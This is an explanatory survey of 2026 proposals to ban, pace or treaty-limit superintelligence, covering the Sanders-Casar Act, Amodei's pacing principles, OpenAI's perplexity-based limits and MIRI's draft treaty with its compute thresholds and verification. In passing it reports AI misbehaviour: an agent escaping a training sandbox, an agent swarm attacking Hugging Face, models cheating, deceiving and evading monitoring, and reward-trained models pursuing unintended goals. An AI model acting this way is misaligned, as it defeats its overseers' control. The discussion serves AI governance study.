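Defenders of the Act can answer that no Congress can bind a later one, so "permanent" only means "until repealed." Anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence would have to persuade a future Congress, which is arguably the right body to decide. A stated condition for lifting the ban would also give companies something to lobby over, since they could fund research and argue that the experts now agree. Repeal would be hard, though, because 41 senators can block most bills. A clause requiring Congress to vote on the ban every ten years would address Marcus's objection without letting a group of experts end the ban.

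The Act partly addresses the complaint that it is unilateral. It would commit the United States to seek international agreements and coordination with allies, and to use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would have to work with the State Department on this. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home before there is an international agreement. The ban and the pause would take effect whatever the outcome of international talks, so Marcus's worry remains as long as other countries, especially China, do not agree.

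The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, thinks the Act is out of proportion. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach," which he did not describe in his statement. Earlier in September he had urged President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to make an enforceable, verifiable deal.

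Whether the Act is disproportionate depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with Scholz that catastrophe is the most likely outcome will find 20-year sentences moderate, while someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still want strict tests, but not a law that could end every large training run for years. Casar's skinny bill would be a narrower first step, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported on December 1 that the sponsors were still pressing for the full Act. Dario Amodei had by then proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, but some safety experts said his proposal would still allow dangerous progress.

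Schlangen objects that the Act would punish people for what a system could do, even if it has done no harm. The law already does this with some other dangers. For example, possessing anthrax without registering with the government is a federal crime even if nobody falls ill. But a scientist can look up whether a bacterium is on the official list, and the maximum sentence for unregistered possession is five years. An AI developer would have to decide whether its model "greatly" speeds up research, and could go to prison for up to 20 years.

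The vagueness matters more because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and ignore it. An engineer whose model developed a forbidden ability without warning would have a defence, but an executive whose safety team had predicted the ability would not. If the law required intent, that executive could avoid conviction by never ordering the test that would confirm the prediction.

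So there is a good reason to include recklessness, at least for a real superintelligence. It is harder to justify for the precursor traits, because developers know that almost every capable model carries some risk of deceiving people. A prosecutor could therefore call nearly any large training run reckless. Congress could fix much of this by protecting developers who stop work and promptly report a forbidden trait, and by having the department publish the tests that define each trait. Developers who discovered a dangerous system could then report it without risking prison, which would be reserved for those who hid one, as Alder's executives did.

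### Prospects

Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far weaker rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the two sponsors will have to introduce it again.

They will do so in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Candidates backed by AI safety groups did well and those backed by the industry did poorly, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The movement also has some support across party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and the right-wing strategist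 Steve Bannon both already oppose data centres, and Bannon signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

Polls suggest that the public would accept strict rules, but not necessarily these ones:

- In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, which surveyed 2,000 American adults, the 64% who opposed developing superintelligence for now were supporting a ban with a condition attached, which the Act lacks.
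- YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. This is closer to what Sobel and Sanders propose, although a campaign for a ban paid for the poll.
- Gallup gave 3,128 American adults a choice in spring 2025. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development even if that meant fewer rules.

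The Gallup question is the most informative about slowing down, because it mentions a downside. None of the three mentioned prison sentences or dissolving companies. All three are also old for this subject and predate the Hugging Face attack. AP-NORC found in October 2026 that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but people can think that and still oppose a permanent ban.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He can veto any bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A temporary limit on recursive self-improvement might attract enough Republicans to persuade him to sign it, particularly if he had reached an agreement with China. The full Act would probably have to wait until another president takes office,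 in January 2029 at the earliest.

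## Slowing the leading companies without stopping them

Several heads of AI companies share Sanders and Casar's worry about losing control of AI but don't want a ban. They prefer pacing, which would slow development without stopping it. A post on the blog Noahpinion suggested that the extra time could be used to improve alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, and to tighten security at biology labs.

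Suppose a company has just trained a model that can do most of its researchers' work. With no new rules, the company could start using the model to build its successor the same day. Under the Sanders-Casar Act, the company would have to remove that ability or get rid of the model. Under pacing, the company could keep the model but would have to let outsiders examine it, and would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

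### How pacing gained ground

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown, but signing did not commit anyone to slow down.

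Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta AI, Shengjia Zhao. All four have a large say in how fast their companies' models improve. If even they felt they needed government help to slow down, the competitive pressure must be strong.

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

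Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about such dangers by studying them. Current models do sometimes cheat and deceive, and researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

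His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
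3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government support because, as Amodei notes, some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. He probably means competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Other company heads reacted within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had taken a more general position by July. That month, a Google researcher who signed the employees' statement listed him among the AI leaders who publicly supported having the ability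 to slow down.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the outline in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause.

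Companies would have to carry out a **risk assessment** each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, covering how well they could align, monitor and secure it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Anthropic's June framework would allow six months between overall risk reports, and assessing each new model would close that gap.

**Testing and auditing** would give outsiders a chance to find problems the company missed. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test every frontier model. Amodei's June testing plan already relied on outside evaluators, but the developer would have chosen its own.

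**Embedded evaluators** would examine the company as well as its models. They would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described. For example, if a company reported that it monitors everything its agents do, an evaluator with an employee's access could find out whether anyone reads the alerts.

The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also block training or internal use, which makes this power broader than the one in Anthropic's June framework. The decision would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Congress could adopt the June framework's penalties, which included fines and a bar on further deployments, for companies that skipped an assessment or shut out their evaluators. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any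 process could avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

**A speed limit on self-improvement** is the most original of the five. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as filtering data. He wants the law to prevent the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. Under his proposal, after a developer trained a model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

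To enforce this rule, regulators would need to know when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards. Embedded evaluators could check both against the company's records. Deciding which models are "significantly" more capable would be harder. A company might release ten small improvements, none of them significant on its own, and never have to wait. If a company did have to wait, its researchers could keep working with the previous model, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days.

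**Pacing the frontier**, the last principle, would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." Regulators would have to measure both the model and its safeguards. Any model over the threshold could be halted until its safeguards caught up. Amodei's plan differs from a ban mainly because it lets everything below the threshold continue and states what would end the halt.

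Lifland thinks this is the wrong way to pace AI for now and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute is easier to measure than whether safeguards are adequate, but only Amodei's thresholds target dangerous capabilities directly.

All five principles would add to existing law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that following the new law should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. Amodei is stricter than Aguirre in refusing a safe harbour for compliance, but more lenient in holding companies liable only when they were careless.

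### OpenAI's rising limit

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise these limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

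Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. By that reasoning, a company that solved alignment would still have to hold back from building one. A safety standard that required only that AI do what its operators wanted would permit such a system.

The proposal lacks the details that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not set a first limit, name a body to check compliance or specify a consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits." He would be right if each company could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough, but the companies would have a real limit if they agreed in advance on what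 the first one was and what evidence was needed to pass it.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure its perplexity, testers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each actual next token. The model's loss, *L*, is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

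Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over again," and treat each word as one token. Two models read "The kettle" and then predict the rest, one word at a time:

| Word that came next | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| boiled | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| over | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| again | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **Loss** | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| **Perplexity** | 4 | 2.5 |

Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Model B's is lower, equivalent to a choice among about two and a half, so model B would be closer to any limit.

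Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly as models get better at this kind of prediction. Measuring perplexity also avoids the main weakness of compute caps. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the model falls further below a compute cap, but its perplexity stays the same.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gives is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

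Companies would first have to measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, and that this lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second model looks much better even though it isn't. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, though the companies would still have to agree on the test text.

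### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports these in detail.

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on the same measure, 137 against 149. A minimum allowed loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

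He also thinks companies could easily cheat. A company could change its training, at almost no cost, to make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because the limit would not count it. Kaplan considers that riskier, since a model trained by reward can learn to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

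OpenAI's own figures support the main objection. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) and found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If companies had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without reaching it. However, OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

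Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several, alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These other measures are closer to the real dangers, but they are harder to take and to compare across companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since its models would be the first to reach a limit on perplexity per token. Testers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so a regulator could use it as an early warning and base its decision on the other tests.

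### What the companies have done

Anthropic quickly kept its promise on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It had separately signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

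Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. But it could still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers."

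A company trying to slow the frontier has a reasonable excuse for redacting evidence, because publishing its best methods would help rivals catch up. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government regulator with a duty of confidentiality could examine the evidence without publishing it, which is a good argument for making this kind of oversight government-run and compulsory.

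With his second essay, Amodei announced two more steps. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect these steps to cost the company much.

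Nobody outside Anthropic can punish it for ending the 14-day wait early. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so Anthropic could probably make the wait enforceable by adding it to its framework.

OpenAI's main steps have been temporary slowdowns. In August, it said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but a few weeks later Outlook Business described GPT-6 Astra as recently introduced. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

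Within three months of their chief executives' calls for a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models stronger than any they had released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored far above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Pachocki's chart includes an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Neither company broke a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing "does not mean halting model training." But outsiders cannot tell how much faster the companies would otherwise have gone.

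So far, the companies have copied each other's disclosures more readily than each other's delays. OpenAI published its loss figures on November 22. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic did so four days later. This fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top," in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it.

### Should the companies set their own pace?

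Dave Karpf, who has analysed tech executives' manifestos for years, thinks the whole arrangement trusts the wrong people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expected the company to revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He also thought the proposals would favour Anthropic over its rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture.

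Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

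Evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would work beside equally skilled people making five times as much. Karpf thinks such evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. That hope may make them reluctant to embarrass the company. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

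Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He wants a law that requires embedded evaluators at every frontier company and lets a government block models. If Congress passed it, the comparison with banks would hold. Anthropic also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, but they could still hope for a job there. Congress could require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed, and could pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

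### The case that slowing down is not enough

Many supporters of a halt think pacing would only delay the same outcome. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h. After the 14-day pledge, he revised that figure to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

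Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait.

Lifland tried to allow for this with a model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, those delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would add only two or three days of delay, because the company's other research would continue. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining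 run is slightly too low.

If the estimates are even roughly right, the waiting period would provide less than half a year, not the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from an agency lengthening the wait, the capability thresholds, or an agreement among companies. Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short. He expects people to need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, which is longer than the American lead over China would allow without an international agreement. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind China.

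Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy as well as its timetable. He thinks that when a company races towards superintelligence to set a good example, its rivals copy the racing too. Because he considers even Anthropic's standards far from adequate, he doesn't think the example justifies the racing.

Amodei can reply that researchers learn to control powerful models by studying them, which is why he argued that a pause in 2023 would have wasted the time. During a long halt, they might run out of useful experiments on existing models. This was a good reason not to stop in 2023, but it is weaker now. By his own account, current models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment, so researchers could study them for a long time before they needed stronger ones.

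Amodei and his critics disagree most about how hard it will be to control a superintelligence. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, but the law he proposes would let the government block the next training run even if Anthropic disagreed.

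## An international treaty to halt development

A US law could block Anthropic's next training run, but it would have no force over one in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi. Supporters of a treaty see national rules as only a start, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, whichever country built it. The Sanders-Casar Act would require the US government to seek international agreements, but their terms would still have to be written. The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each.

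### Why a halt would have to be worldwide

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The countries that stopped would then have lost their lead without preventing the dangerous system from being built.

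This argument assumes that no country would gain by building the system first, because nobody could control it. A government that expected to control a superintelligence might hurry to build one. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

For now, only some countries could build AGI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 actors could gather enough chips to train a leading model. At first, a treaty would mainly have to bind the few countries where those actors work. Other countries would also need to join so that companies could not move there to avoid the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and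 China would sign and then press the rest to join.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build one. The limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
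- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs approval beforehand and monitoring throughout.
- A run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs no permission.

The ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's compute cap, or roughly a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 is thought to have used. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody can predict what scale of training will produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing AI models, including those trained with far more compute than the ban would allow.

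A hospital group in Brazil that wanted to train a model on patient records with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would first report the run to the treaty's technical body and give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then go to the data centre, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and each approve the run in writing. The technical body could relax these rules for medical projects. Unless it did so, either inspector could refuse without giving a reason under the draft, so a government could use this power to hold back a foreign competitor.

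The training limits depend on a limit on chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It works twice as fast at 8-bit precision, but chips usually reach only about half their rated speed in training, so the two effects cancel out:

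16 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

10<sup>22</sup> FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

A prohibited run is a hundred times larger, so the biggest unmonitored cluster would need two years to complete one.

Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, move chips where necessary and submit a register of every chip's type and location, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy an arrangement from nuclear control, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without having joined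 the nuclear treaty.

Limits on chips would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, at which rate one H100 could do the work of 16 within about two and a half years. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered computers. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research that the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

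In the United States, a ban on publishing ideas would probably be challenged in court. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

#### Who would run it

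An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The Council could also amend the agreement for all parties. Other countries, such as India or France, could suggest changes and attend a conference every three years, but would have no vote. This makes the agreement quick to adapt, but makes it much harder to persuade the other 190 or so countries to accept it.

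A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions" against any country trying to build a superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the treaty. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

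A country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs," and many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack. The threat would also be far more credible against a small state than against one with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

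#### How it would end

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. But the draft articles contain none of these conditions, so in practice the halt would continue until the United States and China both agreed to relax it or one of them left the agreement.

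Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending it. He explains that such criteria are hard to write because a condition that captures the real level of risk, such as progress in alignment, is difficult to verify, while one that everybody can verify, such as a date, may have little to do with risk. AI companies would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition. He recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out the conditions. That avoids a long argument before anyone signs, but governments would join without knowing what conditions would end the treaty.

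A member could withdraw from MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Finke suggests four months, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. With a 12-month wait, a non-member could build a data centre and train a model before any member was free to compete. MIRI's longer period protects the countries that stay, which would be expected to stop the non-member by other means.

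### Two earlier designs

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti and Wasil proposed a shorter treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023). It also bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it bans human-level AI however little compute it needs. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it. Members would review the cap every year in Geneva and would have to rehearse stopping a dangerous training run. But Miotti and Wasil left inspections and the enforcement agency to later negotiations, so a country could ratify the cap before anyone could check that others obeyed it.

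Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a different solution to the race a month earlier. One multinational institution, MAGIC, would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, cloud companies would refuse to run training above a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MAGIC's scientists would work in isolated, heavily guarded facilities, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to make provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would build stronger systems only if they succeeded.

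A monopoly would remove the pressure to cut corners, but a mistake or theft at MAGIC could release the most advanced AI in the world, and whoever controlled the institution would have enormous power. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several competing research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a small network of laboratories as a compromise. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) combines the two plans by having MAGIC administer the compute cap and maintain a "kill switch," a tested procedure for halting development or withdrawing a model anywhere in an emergency.

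| | MIRI's draft | Global compute cap | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP outside the institution |
| Rules below the limit | Approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | National regulation from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | National oversight from a lower threshold, with no number |
| Who decides | The United States and China | All members, then a new agency | The member states' joint institution |
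| What a member gets | Continued access to AI chips under monitoring | A promise to share the benefits of safe AI, and a crisis hotline | A say in AI development and a share of its benefits |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 6 months | No rule proposed |
| What would end the halt | Agreement between the United States and China | Compelling evidence that the agency can build advanced AI safely | No end proposed; MAGIC advances as it proves systems safe |

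The treaties differ more in their incentives to join than in their limits. MIRI's treaty has the strongest incentive, because a country that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members and would risk an attack if it tried to build its own superintelligence. But for a country with few chips, this is mostly a threat to take away something it already has. MAGIC offers such a country more. Its first products might be medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share, and later members would divide the profits from general-purpose systems. But the most valuable benefits would depend on the safety research succeeding, and members might have no access to that research, since Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict it for security. Miotti and Wasil's treaty offers the least, because it only commits members to work on sharing benefits "in good faith."

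### Checking that others comply

Neither Washington nor Beijing would stop on the other's word. Treaty verification would start with finding the data centres, and how hard that is depends on their size. Scher and colleagues rate the methods for clusters of different sizes:

| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to train past 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for monitoring it | Can satellites find it? |
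|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Not reliably |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The largest sites are easy to find with existing methods. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with power lines and substations that satellites can photograph. The waste heat is visible too. An inspector might still have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody had converted one. Small clusters are harder to find this way because sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

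Mid-sized clusters are the worrying cases. At 2025 prices, a government could hide 1,000 H100s in an ordinary building for around $31 million and exceed the training limit in under two weeks. The same cluster would take about four months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and just over three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10<sup>26</sup>, so if the cluster's owners had algorithms as good as Anthropic's, they could match one of those models within about three years, and sooner if they could train across several hidden clusters.

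Counting new chips is fairly easy, because TSMC makes most of the processors and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could monitor their factories using existing methods, although China's growing domestic chip industry would need its own inspectors. Older chips are harder to trace. Investigators could compare sales records with what owners declare, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could exceed the training limit in three hours.

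Next, inspectors must check what the declared chips are computing. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections than running one, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not train them. Scher and colleagues think that reliable checks now require people on site and that the chips must otherwise stay switched off. Remote monitoring through the chips themselves would be less intrusive, but they expect that securing it against a determined government will take another two to five years.

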